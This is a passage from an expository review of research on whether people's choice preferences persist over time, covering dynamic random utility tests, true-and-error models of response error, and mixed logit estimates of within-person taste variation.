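Li obtains an equally complete answer for three options when the data include the full menu. The subtraction that gives the share of zxy in a single period, applied to both periods, gives the share of people who hold zxy twice:

P(x from {x, y}, x from {x, y}) − P(x from {x, y}, x from {x, y, z}) − P(x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, y}) + P(x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, y, z}).

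For example, if half of the choosers hold xyz and half hold zxy, all of them pick x from {x, y} and half pick it from the full menu. The first three terms are therefore 1, ½ and ½, however long the rankings last. The last term and the share who hold zxy twice are both 0.50 for fixed types, 0.40 for L = 0.6 and 0.25 for redrawn types.

Similar calculations give the shares of all 36 pairs. Adding up the six pairs that repeat a ranking gives the share of people with the same ranking in both periods, which is larger than L because some people draw their old ranking again. Li proves that a unique distribution over the pairs exists if and only if Marginal Consistency holds and none of the calculated shares is negative. The result extends to any number of periods. If the last period has more than three options, the dynamic model still fits whenever a wider set of such differences is non-negative,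 but the distribution may not be unique.

Li also describes work by Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick (2021) on two people who choose at the same time, which is mathematically the same problem as one person choosing in two periods. They give conditions that characterise the joint choices when at least one of the two people has no more than three options, and show by counterexample that these conditions are not enough for larger sets.

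#### Four options and a result from physics

With four options, stability can hold even when no distribution over pairs of rankings fits the choices. In the hotel example, guests choose from either {a, b} or {c, d} in each of two periods, where a and c are in the mountains and b and d are at the beach. Suppose every guest chooses the same scenery both times, except that those who face {c, d} twice always switch. For every pair of menus, half the guests choose the mountains in each period, so stability holds. A guest's two rankings determine four choices, one for each menu in each period. If the first-period choice from {a, b} matches both second-period choices, and the first-period choice from {c, d} matches the second-period choice from {a, b}, then all four choices are the same and the guest cannot switch when facing {c, d} twice. Any pair of rankings can therefore satisfy at most three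 of the four patterns (the three matches and the switch), so the patterns' probabilities can add up to at most 3, but in this example they add up to 4.

This limit is a form of the CHSH inequality, which physicists use to study separated particles. Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024) apply it to choice theory in *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*. The August 2026 version of the paper subsumes some of the results on the dynamic model and renames stability "no-signaling". It shows that, when each choice has two possible menus of two options, the data are consistent with the chooser handling each menu separately if and only if they satisfy no-signaling and the CHSH inequalities. A chooser whose data violate these conditions may have adjusted one choice to the combination of menus, for example to hedge.

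For larger problems, both papers test whether a distribution over pairs of rankings exists by adding imaginary copies of the second-period choice. If there is such a distribution, the analyst can extend the data to any number of copies without making the choice in one copy depend on the menus offered in the others. Otherwise, the extension becomes impossible once there are enough copies. The 2023 paper shows that checking ever more copies gives an exact answer in the limit. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* proves that a finite number is enough, without assuming that choosers maximise anything.

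### From exact conditions to a statistical test

All these conditions concern true frequencies. Estimates from a sample will often violate one of them slightly even when the model is correct, so the researcher needs to know how large a violation chance could produce. In 2018, Kitamura and Stoye published what is now the standard test, and Hubner (2026) sets out its steps in *It's complicated*.

The analyst starts with a matrix that has one column for each type the hypothesis allows, and looks for the non-negative shares that bring the predicted frequencies closest to the observed ones. With n for the sample size, p for the observed frequencies and Ω for a matrix of weights, the test statistic is the smallest possible value of

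n(p − Aν)′Ω(p − Aν).

The test statistic is zero if some mixture of rankings fits the data exactly. To judge a positive value, the analyst uses a bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the data after shifting the frequencies so that the hypothesis holds. The p-value is the proportion of these samples whose statistic is at least as large as the original. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a fit this poor.

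An ordinary bootstrap is unreliable here because the best fit usually gives many types a share of zero, the lowest value possible. Kitamura and Stoye therefore require every type to have at least a tiny share. This minimum shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error.

The same procedure tests fixed types if the analyst keeps only the columns that repeat a ranking. It does not work directly for redrawn types, because the average of two product distributions is generally not a product distribution, so the set of permitted shares is not convex. For redrawn types, the researcher can test whether the joint frequencies equal the products of the separate frequencies. A failure shows that the same chooser's answers are related, but personal leanings can also cause this, as in the third population of guests.

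### A panel of 2,135 lottery choosers

Kashaev and colleagues apply the test to an experiment that Aguiar and co-workers ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in August and September 2018. The 2,135 participants chose between three lotteries. The first gave 0 or 50 tokens with equal chances, the second gave 10 or 30 tokens with equal chances, and the third was a half-and-half mixture of the other two. Each person chose once from each of the three possible pairs, in random order, and was paid for one randomly selected choice.

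About 92% of participants made choices that fit a single ranking, and the remaining 8% chose in a cycle. Kashaev and colleagues treat 8% as a substantial failure because the experiment had little power to detect inconsistency. Two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles, so even people who tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle only 25% of the time.

The dynamic model allows 6³ = 216 sequences of rankings. Kashaev and colleagues test it on 48 joint frequencies, because people could see the pairs in six orders and give eight possible sets of answers in each. Using 999 bootstrap samples, they obtain a p-value of 0.72, so they do not reject the model. They also report that, in simulations of the same design, the test had high power against data that violate the model.

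They do reject the version that requires expected utility in every period, with a p-value below 0.001. This version is much more restrictive because the third lottery is a mixture of the first two. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers one of those two to the other must rank the mixture between them. This leaves only two of the six rankings, and therefore eight sequences instead of 216. Betweenness preferences allow the same two rankings, so the result counts equally against disappointment aversion and weighted expected utility, at least if people answer without error.

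The p-value of 0.72 is no evidence that preferences persist. Redrawn types are a special case of the dynamic model, so a population in which nobody keeps a ranking for more than one choice would also pass the test. The 8% rate of cycles does not show whether rankings persist either. Fixed rankings produce that rate if each answer has an independent 9% chance of being a response error, but redrawn rankings produce it without any errors if 91% of people choose the second lottery over the first and 91% choose the second over the third. We also cannot check how often people repeated a choice, because nobody saw the same pair twice.

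Kashaev and colleagues suggest that participants may have made mistakes in valuing the lotteries, perhaps because they were tired or still learning, and that the dynamic model can treat such mistakes as temporary changes of taste. This reading is reasonable, but it means the dynamic model can fit well whether each person has one lasting ranking, a new ranking for every choice, or anything in between.

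To show persistence, a researcher would have to reject the hypothesis that types are redrawn for every choice, then calculate the smallest share of people who could have kept the same ranking, given the joint frequencies of their choices. This minimum can be low even when people mostly repeat their choices. If 80% of hotel guests choose the same option from {a, b} twice, at most 80% kept their whole ranking, and possibly nobody did, because a guest who always prefers a to b may still change their mind about c and d. Repeating more of the menus narrows the range of possible shares.

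### Do singles and couples have the same preferences?

Hubner uses the Kitamura and Stoye test to check whether partnered men have the same distribution of preferences as single men, and partnered women the same distribution as single women. Economists studying how couples divide their spending often assume that people have the same preferences in a relationship as they would alone. This assumption is hard to test because household surveys usually record what a couple buys together, not what each partner consumes.

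The method combines each couple with a single man and a single woman into what Hubner calls a configuration. A configuration is preference-stable if both partners have the same preferences as their single counterparts. With three goods and three periods, single people fall into 64 types by their purchases and couples into 512, so there are 512 × 64 × 64 = 2,097,152 possible configurations. Only 2,996 meet the conditions that rational choice and stable preferences impose on purchases. These become the columns of the matrix, and the null hypothesis is that some mixture of them reproduces the observed frequencies for couples, single men and single women.

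The main results come from three panels of households without children. For the Russian and Spanish panels, Hubner repeats the test on ten different sets of periods.

| Panel | Periods in each test | Couples | Singles | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch (LISS) | 2009, 2010 and 2012 | 605 | 463 | 0.000 |
| Russian (RLMS) | three years | 252–328 | 212–308 | 0.002–0.176, two below 0.05 |
| Spanish (ECPF) | three quarters | 93–154 | 4–15 | 0.004–0.498, four below 0.05 |

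Hubner concludes that the evidence is against stable preferences in all three countries, but only the Dutch result is clear. The Russian tests reject stable preferences at the 5% level in two of ten cases. Hubner attributes the failures to reject partly to small samples and partly to limited price variation, since little can be learned about preferences from purchases if prices hardly change between periods. In Hubner's simulations, 500 households of each kind are enough to detect a population in which 15% do not have stable preferences, but all the Russian samples are smaller. Even the Spanish rejections are doubtful because the samples contain so few singles. Some types of single person may be missing by chance, which makes it harder for any mixture to fit.

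The Dutch result remains when people of similar age and education are compared. The test rejects the hypothesis in four of six groups, with p-values of 0.004 or less. It does not reject it among the youngest and oldest college graduates, where the p-values are about 0.14. The evidence is weaker for housing, transport and energy, which couples can share. To include these goods, Hubner has to assume that every household shares them to the same degree.

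A rejection does not show that anyone's preferences changed. People who like eating out may be more likely to find a partner, in which case singles and couples would differ even if everyone kept the same preferences for life. The test cannot separate this kind of selection from a change in preferences because it does not follow anyone into or out of a relationship. It also assumes that each person's preferences stay constant over the three periods, but in the Dutch panel, 83 of the 463 singles (18%) made purchases that no fixed preference could explain.

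## Telling a changed preference from a response error

Someone who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday may have changed their mind, or may have misread the question on one of the two days. The dynamic model in the previous section cannot separate these explanations, because it can treat any mistake as a brief change of taste. Psychologists who study choices between gambles try to distinguish errors from changed preferences by asking every question at least twice within a short session. They assume that nobody's preferences change during a session, so two different answers to the same question must involve a response error. They use these mismatches to estimate how often people make errors, then check whether answers differ more between sessions than errors alone would explain.

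### One question asked twice

We cannot work out the error rate from a single answer per person. If 66% of people choose A over B, it could be that 66% prefer A and nobody makes a mistake, that 70% prefer A and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66), or that everyone prefers A and answers wrongly 34% of the time.

The true-and-error model describes what happens when the same people answer again. A proportion p truly prefer A and the rest truly prefer B. Each answer departs from the true preference with probability e, independently of every other answer. People can choose A twice either because they prefer A and make no errors or because they prefer B and make two. The other combinations work in the same way:

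P(A twice) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(B twice) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

The table compares this model with one in which people redraw their preference for every answer and make no errors.

| Account | A both times | One of each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% truly prefer A, 10% error | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Redrawn each time, 66% for A | 44% | 45% | 12% |

Changed preferences and response errors can both lead 66% of people to choose A on any given occasion. But people who redraw their preferences each time would change their choice between occasions two and a half times as often as people who keep the same preferences and sometimes respond in error.

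The equation for one of each does not contain p, so a researcher can use the observed reversal rate to solve for e. If 18% of people reverse their answer, e must be 10%. (An error rate of 90% would also solve the equation, but the model requires errors to be rarer than correct answers.) The researcher can then calculate the true share from the frequency of A, which is 66%: p = (0.66 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.70.

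Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, traces the method to Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who wanted to know in 1971 whether errors alone could explain why some people's preferences seemed to depend on how they evaluated a gamble. The same equations apply to one person who answers twice in each of many sessions, where p is the share of sessions in which that person prefers A.

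In both uses the errors are independent, but the answers usually are not, because a first choice of A makes a true preference for A more likely. The answers are independent when the population, or the person, has only one true preference. If that preference is for A and the error rate is 34%, the result is exactly the second row of the table. Frequent reversals therefore cannot show whether someone redraws a preference for every answer or has a single preference and often answers wrongly.

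### What counts as an error

People can make errors when they read the question, remember the options, compare them or press the button. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares this with lifting two gold coins, one of 100 grams and one of 105. Everyone wants the heavier coin, but people judge the lighter one to be heavier about one time in five.

The model counts a mistake that someone makes every time as a true preference, not a response error. Suppose one gamble pays $10, $9 or $8 with equal chances and another always pays $8. The first is never worse and usually better, but a person with the rule "take the sure thing" will choose the second every time. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, warns against reading too much into the word "true", since a true preference may depend on the instructions and on the other questions in the experiment,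 and may disappear once someone points out the mistake.

Earlier researchers often assumed that every question had the same error rate, or that errors depended only on how close the two options were in value. The logit model in the first section makes the second assumption. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) repeats a well-known counterexample to that assumption. Someone who cannot decide between trips to Paris and Rome picks each half the time. They will always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but adding the dollar to Rome leaves them just as undecided between Rome and Paris. The chance of choosing an option therefore can't depend only on the difference in value. Researchers can estimate a separate error rate for each question by repeating it.

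One error rate per question may still be too few, because people who prefer A may make fewer mistakes than people who prefer B. Suppose 65% of people choose A twice, 15% choose B twice and 20% choose each once. With a single error rate, the estimates are 11% for errors and 82% for the share who prefer A. If each preference has its own error rate, any share between about 65% and 85% fits the data perfectly. The data still rule out everyone preferring A, which is enough to test whether anyone prefers a plainly worse gamble.

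Asking people three times while their preferences stay the same would identify the share who prefer A and both error rates, but only with a large sample, because very different shares can predict similar answers. With error rates that fit the first two answers, a share of 65% implies that 60% of people will choose A all three times, and a share of 80% implies that 58% will.

### Three pairs at once

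To look for rankings instead of single preferences, researchers ask about each of the three pairs from x, y and z twice. A person can then hold one of eight preference patterns, which are the six rankings and two cycles. The six answers can combine in 64 ways. To find the probability of a combination, researchers take each pattern's share, multiply it by the error rate eᵢ for every answer about pair i that contradicts the pattern and by 1 − eᵢ for every answer that agrees, then add the results for all eight patterns. For example, someone with the ranking xyz has probability (1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²(1 − e₃)² of giving six answers that all agree with it.

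The 64 frequencies provide 63 independent numbers, and the model has ten free parameters (seven shares and three error rates), which leaves 53 degrees of freedom for testing it. The researcher first checks whether the model fits, then sets the shares of the two cycles to zero and checks whether the fit gets significantly worse. If it does, response error alone cannot explain the cycles in the answers.

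If people make response errors, a violation of the triangle inequality also does not rule out transitive preferences. Suppose a person always holds the ranking xyz, but makes errors 10% of the time when comparing x with y or y with z, and 30% of the time when comparing x with z. This person chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% and x over z 70%. The first two frequencies minus the third equal 1.1, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1.

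### The dispute over independence

In 2010 and 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober instead asked whether each person's choice frequencies could come from a mixture of rankings, without trying to estimate errors. Cha, Choi and colleagues describe the experiment in *Reply* (2013). Eighteen people each made 800 choices in one session. Most were between gambles such as a 37.5% chance of $25.20 and a 45.8% chance of $22.40. These gambles were similar to the ones Amos Tversky used in 1969, when he claimed to show cyclic preferences. There were three sets of five gambles, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as books and coffee. Participants saw each of the ten pairs in a set 20 times, with at least three other questions between any two pairs from the same set.

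The test checks whether the choice frequencies satisfy the triangle inequality. It rejected the mixture of rankings in only two of the 54 data sets (three from each of 18 people), both from the same person. But to determine how large a violation chance could produce, the test relies on two assumptions about the 20 answers to each question: one answer carries no information about the next (independence), and the probability of each answer does not change during the experiment (stationarity).

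#### Birnbaum's objection

In the 2011 paper, Birnbaum argued that both assumptions fail, and that choice frequencies can then be misleading about how people choose, as with the cyclic mixtures that satisfy the triangle inequality. Part of the evidence came from an earlier study in which 327 people answered each of ten questions twice. On one question, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times and 71 changed their answer. If the two answers had been independent, about 146 people would have changed. The data strongly violated independence on all ten questions, and the true-and-error model fitted all ten.

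The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks because, with one question asked twice, the model can match nearly any rate of agreement between the two answers. The only remaining test is whether as many people switch from safe to risky as from risky to safe. People who each draw a new preference from their own mixture every time they answer would also pass this test, so the data don't rule out that explanation, although they do rule out everyone drawing from the same mixture.

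Birnbaum's evidence about individuals comes from the Regenwetter experiment. If answers are independent and stationary, a person's answers in round 3 should be no more similar to those in round 4 than to those in round 19. In the first set of cash gambles, 15 of the 18 people gave more similar answers in rounds that were closer together. The median correlation between the agreement of two rounds and the distance between them was −0.58. Each correlation uses agreement averaged over all pairs of rounds the same distance apart, so it measures how consistently agreement changes with distance, not how much it changes.

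Birnbaum turned this into a formal test in 2012 and added a second test based on how much the number of reversals varies across pairs of rounds. Suppose someone holds one ranking in some rounds and the opposite ranking in others. Any two rounds will then differ on either none or all of the ten questions, whereas independent answers with even odds would differ on about five. To find out how unusual a result is, the researcher shuffles the 20 answers to each question separately, thousands of times, which keeps every choice frequency the same but breaks any connection between questions or between neighbouring rounds.

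#### The reply

Cha and colleagues objected that nobody knew how often these tests would give a false alarm. For each of several sets of choice probabilities, they simulated 3,000 data sets with independent answers. Tests that should have given false alarms 5% of the time gave them 4.2% to 6.4% of the time, depending on the probabilities and on which option the researcher labelled a success.

Cha and colleagues also applied the tests to the other two thirds of the data, which Birnbaum had not analysed. No participant had significant results in all three sets. Since questions from the three sets alternated throughout the session, they saw no sensible way for a person's answers to be independent in one set and dependent in another. They added that if the tests did detect real violations, the lack of replication might mean the violations were very small.

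An older test, which counts how often a person changes their answer from one presentation of a question to the next, was significant in only about 3% of 540 cases. If someone who is evenly split on a question keeps their preference from one presentation to the next with probability 0.2 and otherwise draws again, we estimate that the test would detect this in about one case in six. It could therefore easily miss such weak persistence in one person's answers to one question. But if persistence had been that strong on most questions, and most people had been evenly split, far more than 3% of the results should have been significant.

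Their third argument was that the statistical test assumes independence but the mixture model does not. The triangle inequality holds even if the shares of the rankings change during the experiment, because the average of the old and new mixtures is itself a mixture of rankings. They also repeated the analysis without the first four presentations of each question, in case people had still been getting used to the task. The mixture of rankings fitted about as well as before.

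Finally, Cha and colleagues criticized the true-and-error model's own assumption about time. The researcher decides which answers form a block and assumes that preferences can change between blocks but not within them, although participants don't know where one block ends and the next begins. In the Regenwetter experiment, some questions came up for the second time before others had appeared once. If preferences could also change within blocks, the model could fit any data.

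#### Birnbaum's answer

Cha and colleagues described a version of the true-and-error model that implies independent answers. In the 2013 paper, Birnbaum replied that this was only the special case with a single true preference. If 63% of people truly prefer one option and the error rate is 11%, for example, 60% choose it on any given occasion and 50% choose it both times, compared with 36% if answers were independent. Data could also contradict the general model, for instance if 25% of people switched from A to B and only 5% from B to A.

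Birnbaum then reanalysed all three sets of gambles. Reversals became more common with distance in 42 of the 54 data sets, and in 17 of the 18 people once he combined the sets. Of the 108 significance tests Cha and colleagues reported, 29 were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance would produce five or six. He argued that replication did not require every person to fail in every set, because 20 answers per question give the tests little power. He also pointed out that the older test examines each question separately, so it cannot detect connections between answers to different questions.

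The false-alarm rates that Cha and colleagues found are too close to 5% to explain 29 significant results. Each person contributes six of the 108 tests, so the tests are not independent, and Birnbaum's calculation that the odds are below one in a billion is too strong. But the trend goes in the same direction in nearly everyone, so it is hard to argue that these people answered independently throughout, even if the dependence was modest.

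Cha and colleagues are right that a mixture of rankings need not produce independent answers. If people keep a ranking for a while, the answers they give close together in time should be more alike. This dependence causes problems for the mixture test, but it is also the evidence one would look for to show that types last.

In three studies, Birnbaum and Jeffrey Bahra gave 136 people repeated blocks of choices, separated by many other questions. Eighteen of these people reversed their answers to all 20 questions between at least one pair of blocks. If answers were independent, the chance of a complete reversal between any given pair of blocks would be highest for a person evenly split on every question, and even then only about one in a million. A person who held one order of preference throughout one block and the opposite order throughout another would produce this result.

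### Thirty sessions with 22 people

In 2013 Birnbaum noted that nobody had yet collected enough answers from individuals to apply the full model to each one. He ran an online experiment to do this in April 2020 and reported it in a 2021 manuscript. Twenty-four students took part, and he excluded two whose answers to repeated questions agreed only about half the time, as random answers would.

The experiment used four sets of three gambles. In one of them, the prize depended on the colour of a marble:

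| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Gamble x pays more than y on two of the three colours, y pays more than z on two, and z pays more than x on two. A person who always picks the gamble that pays more on most of the colours will therefore choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, which is a cycle. Each session showed all twelve pairs twice, with the screen positions swapped, and included two questions in which one gamble was plainly better. Participants completed 30 sessions, so they chose from each of the twelve pairs 60 times.

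According to Birnbaum, 14 of the 22 people changed their true preferences over time. When he combined the true-and-error analysis with the tests of independence, only four people's answers were compatible with a single preference pattern throughout. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart, which suggests that preferences drifted rather than jumping at random between sessions.

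The changes were smaller than one might infer from these counts. On average, people reversed 13.5% of their answers within a session and 18.1% between sessions. If we assume that everyone had the same error rate, the first figure implies that this rate was about 7%. The second then implies that a person's true preferences differed between two sessions on only about 6% of questions. Under this assumption, errors produced most of the reversals even between sessions.

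Seven people had cyclic preferences at least part of the time in at least one set of gambles. Three chose x over y, y over z and z over x, and four had the opposite cycle. One person began with the ranking yxz in two of the sets, switched to a cycle in all four sets after 21 sessions, and gave no other pattern of answers in the last eight sessions. This person's overall choice frequencies satisfied the triangle inequality in every set, so a test based on those frequencies would have missed the cycles.

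Another participant hardly changed. This person chose in a cycle on 110 of 120 occasions in two of the sets, and followed the ranking zxy on 113 of 120 in the other two. So a preference pattern can last through 30 sessions without being a ranking. Persistence shows that something stable lies behind the choices, but determining whether it is a ranking requires answers to all three pairs.

Participants also finished all 30 sessions within two hours, so the results provide little evidence about whether preferences last for days or weeks. Nearly every question offered a choice between a safer gamble and a riskier one with a higher average prize, and Birnbaum suggests that some people may have adopted a rule for this particular task. Five participants chose the safer gamble more than half the time even when it was plainly worse. Two of them did so on all 60 occasions and gave the same answer on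 99% of repeated questions. Their preferences were stable, but they might have changed with a different set of questions.

#### A larger group

Birnbaum's 2023 study tested whether the cycles would appear in a larger sample. Its 220 participants answered each question four times, and its error model allowed two error rates per question. After correction for error, about 3% of preference patterns were cyclic, compared with about 14% in the group analysis of the earlier experiment. Birnbaum comments that 3% may be statistically significant, but that a sceptic could dismiss it as too small to build a theory on. The two studies differed in their participants, number of answers per person and error model, so we can't tell why the percentages differ.

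The same study found more evidence of stable but mistaken choices. Depending on the question, 4% to 18% of preferences were for the plainly worse gamble. Among people who generally preferred safer gambles, the figure was 28% to 45% when the worse gamble was also the safer one. These estimates are corrected for response error, so they should have been close to zero if people preferred the worse gamble only through careless answers.

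### When preferences change during a session

All these estimates assume that true preferences stay the same within a session. Asking one question twice can't test this assumption, because errors and occasional redraws of preferences can produce the same answers, as the first section showed. For instance, people who make no errors, favour A in 66% of draws and have a persistence share of 0.6 give the same answers as the people with a 10% error rate in this section's first table.

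Several questions together provide more information. Suppose a person makes no errors but switches from xyz to zyx between the first and second rounds of questions in 10% of sessions. Each pair then reverses 10% of the time, which the model would fit with an error rate of about 5%. But all three pairs reverse together in 10% of sessions, while independent errors would produce this in only one session in a thousand. The model would fit badly, so the researcher would know that something was wrong.

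Birnbaum and Wan (2020) developed a version of the model in which a person's preferences drift from one session to the next, and showed that the standard analysis recovers the shares of the preference patterns from such data. In *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, Birnbaum and Quan (2020) simulated data in which preferences could also change during a session. The model's fit was significantly poor in every such case, but the analysis still correctly identified whether the simulated person had cyclic preferences, and its estimates of how common each pattern was were surprisingly accurate. The estimated error rates were too high because the model counted changes of preference as errors.

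The simulations are more reassuring about the shares of the patterns than about whether a real experiment would reveal the problem. Each simulated data set contained 10,000 sessions, compared with 30 per person in the experiment. Gradual changes are also harder to detect than a switch to the opposite ranking. In an example from Birnbaum's 2013 paper, a person chooses among three gambles: a 50% chance of $100 (a), a 58% chance of $92 (b) and a 66% chance of $84 (c). As the person's weight on probabilities shifts, the ranking moves from cba to bca, then to bac and finally to abc. Each step changes the answer to only one pair, so a single step in the middle of a session looks much like an error on one question.

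The model failed at the 1% level for three of the 22 participants, when chance would rarely produce more than one failure. One of the three was the person who switched to cycles after 21 sessions. Within sessions, this person's answers also changed in one direction more often than in the other, which independent errors around an unchanging preference cannot explain. Reversals were less frequent within sessions than between them, which shows that some changes took longer than a session. This does not show that preferences stayed fixed during a session, because continuously drifting preferences would produce the same difference.

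A better check would be to ask the same question three times in a session. If people hold one preference and make errors 10% of the time, the first answer matches the second 82% of the time, and the third equally often. If they make no errors but keep their preference with probability 0.6 at each step, agreement with the first answer falls from 82% for the second answer to 71% for the third.

Memory can bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose the error rate is 10%, but a third of people remember their first answer and repeat it. Only 12% then reverse their answer, and the researcher estimates an error rate of 6%. Some errors look like true preferences because people repeated them. Asking a third time would not reveal these errors if people keep repeating them. Researchers can put more questions between the presentations to make the first answer harder to remember, but that also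 gives preferences more time to change.

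## Estimating how long types last and how many there are

Experiments can ask the same question several times, but surveys and travel diaries seldom do. A commuter may choose between train and car thirty times without facing the same fares and journey times twice. To connect such choices, researchers assume a formula for utility that gives each feature of an option a weight, and these weights represent the chooser's tastes. Someone who puts a high weight on time should show it on every trip, whatever the fares, so researchers can estimate how much tastes differ between people and how much they vary between one person's choices. But the estimates depend on the formula, including its assumptions about noise.

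### Three likelihoods

The usual model is the mixed logit. As in an ordinary logit, an option's utility is its value under the chooser's tastes plus fresh noise for every choice. In a mixed logit, the tastes also vary, usually according to a normal distribution whose mean and spread the researcher estimates. Good estimates give a high likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the choices people made.

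Let Pₜ(β) be the logit probability of the option a person chose on occasion t, if their tastes were β. Hess and Giergiczny (2015), in *Intra-respondent heterogeneity in a stated choice survey on wetland conservation in Belarus*, set out three versions of the likelihood. For one person they are:

Redrawn tastes: ∏ₜ ∫ Pₜ(β) f(β) dβ

Fixed tastes: ∫ [∏ₜ Pₜ(β)] f(β) dβ

Two levels: ∫ [∏ₜ ∫ Pₜ(α + γ) h(γ) dγ] g(α) dα

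∏ₜ means multiplying over the person's choices, and each integral is an average over possible tastes. The redrawn-taste model averages separately for each choice and then multiplies, as if a different person answered each time. The fixed-taste model multiplies first and averages once, because the same tastes apply to every choice. In the two-level model, α is the person's usual taste and γ is a deviation from it that applies to a single choice and is zero on average.

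The two-level model includes the other two as special cases. If the variance of γ is zero, the inner integral reduces to Pₜ(α), which gives the fixed-taste model. If the variance of α is zero, everyone has the same usual taste and the outer integral disappears, which gives the redrawn-taste model.

We can check this with commuters who choose twice between train and car. Suppose a taste of +1.39 gives an 80% chance of taking the train and −1.39 gives 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we let α and γ each take two equally likely values.

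| Model | Usual taste α | Deviation γ | Train both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | ±1.39 | 0 | 34% |
| Two levels | ±1.39 | ±1.39 | 30% |
| Redrawn tastes | 0 | ±1.39 | 25% |

Half of all trips in each model are by train. In the middle row, a commuter who usually favours the train has a taste of either 2.77 or 0 on a given day, so the chance of taking it is either 94% or 50%, which averages 72%. The probability of two train journeys is therefore the average of 0.72² and 0.28².

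A commuter whose taste never changes still takes the car 20% of the time, because the noise changes with every choice and can change the ranking. These commuters are like the earlier hotel guests who had a personal leaning but drew a new ranking every time. A good fit for the fixed-taste model is therefore evidence that people's leanings last, but not that anyone keeps one ranking.

Noise and changes in taste both make a person's choices less consistent. Researchers can separate them only because they depend on the menu differently. A change in the weight a person puts on time matters more when the train is an hour slower than when it is five minutes slower, whereas logit noise is equally large in both cases.

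The two-level model also treats deviations as independent across occasions, so a person's first choice is as closely related to their tenth as to their second, if the menus are the same. The between-person share of the variance in a taste is the correlation between one person's tastes on any two occasions. This share measures how much of the taste is permanent, not how long the rest lasts. Moon and Newey (2026), in *Panel Data Estimation of Individual Demand in Markets with Many Consumers*, make the same division, giving each consumer a permanent preference component and one that varies over time. They note that demand models for panel data generally include the varying component because it improves the fit.

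### Evidence from surveys and travel diaries

Studies of repeated choices have usually assumed that each person's tastes stay fixed. Hess and Rose (2009), in *Allowing for intra-respondent variations in coefficients estimated on repeated choice data*, questioned this assumption using a survey of hypothetical route choices and found that a two-level model performed better. A model that contains another as a special case can never fit the same data worse, so a better fit is evidence only if the improvement is larger than the extra parameters would produce by chance. According to Hess and Giergiczny, several other transport studies also report a better fit, although most of the variation in tastes was still between people.

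Hess and Giergiczny applied the two-level model to a less familiar subject, the protection of a wetland in Belarus. In a January 2010 survey, 206 people each made 16 choices between doing nothing and three conservation programmes that differed in method, area and cost. The two-level model fitted better than the simpler ones, and within-person variation was especially high for features that respondents did not know well. This variation showed no trend over the 16 choices, so Hess and Giergiczny attribute it to uncertainty rather than learning or fatigue. When asked directly what they would pay for one programme, 66% of respondents gave a range instead of a single amount.

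Uncertainty is a plausible explanation, but it makes the variation look less like a change of type. At least some of the within-person variation in their model is in the utility formula's constants, which represent a person's general liking for an option apart from its listed features. They acknowledge that a constant that changes at random with every choice has the same effect as additional noise.

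The within-person share was much larger in a study of real journeys. *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity* (Becker, Danaf and colleagues, 2018) analysed a week-long travel diary from Basel, with GPS records of 10,202 trips that 357 people made by car, public transport or bicycle, or on foot. Letting the value of time vary within a person as well as between people added only one parameter but raised the log-likelihood by 401 points. It also raised the median value of an hour's travel time from 8.11 to 13.87 Swiss francs. On the model's logarithmic scale, the standard deviation was 0.816 between people and 0.821 within them, so about half of the variance was within a person.

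The apparent changes in how people in Basel value time may reflect unrecorded differences between their trips. Becker and colleagues point out that GPS data contain little information about the circumstances of a trip, such as how many people were travelling together. A parent with stable tastes who drives only when the children come along would look like someone whose value of time changes from trip to trip.

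### Recovering both kinds of variation

The true tastes in these studies are unknown, so the estimates cannot be checked against them. In *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2011) therefore simulated choices with 31 patterns of variation in tastes and ran more than 16,000 estimations. All the methods they compared, including those that needed less computation, could recover variation between people if the sample was large enough. When tastes also varied within a person, only the most computationally intensive method adequately separated the two kinds of variation.

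The two-level model takes a lot of computation because it has nested integrals, which computers approximate by averaging over random draws. With 200 draws of the usual taste, the fixed-taste model needs 200 logit probabilities for each choice. The two-level model combines each of those draws with, say, 200 draws of the deviation, so it needs 40,000. For 1,000 people with 16 choices each, that is 640 million probabilities every time the computer tries a new set of estimates.

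With too little data, an estimate can be inaccurate even after a long computation. Becker and colleagues simulated 500 people making eight choices each, with a true within-person standard deviation of 0.50. Maximum simulated likelihood, the standard method, took up to 37 hours and estimated it at 0.42. Their Bayesian method, which draws the tastes for each person and each choice in turn, estimated it at 0.49 in just over two hours. With 2,000 people, both methods came within 2% of the true value.

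#### What happens if a model ignores within-person variation

In their main simulation, Becker and colleagues gave 2,000 people eight menus of three cars, with the option of rejecting all three. The cars differed in price, size, colour, origin and whether they were electric. Tastes for large and electric cars varied within a person, and in the most extreme scenario the standard deviation within a person was twice that between people. The table compares the estimates for that scenario.

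| Quantity | True value | Fixed-taste model | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of a large car | 2.49 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| Standard deviation between people, large | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Average value of an electric car | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Standard deviation between people, electric | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Typical size of the noise | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between tastes for domestic and dark cars | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

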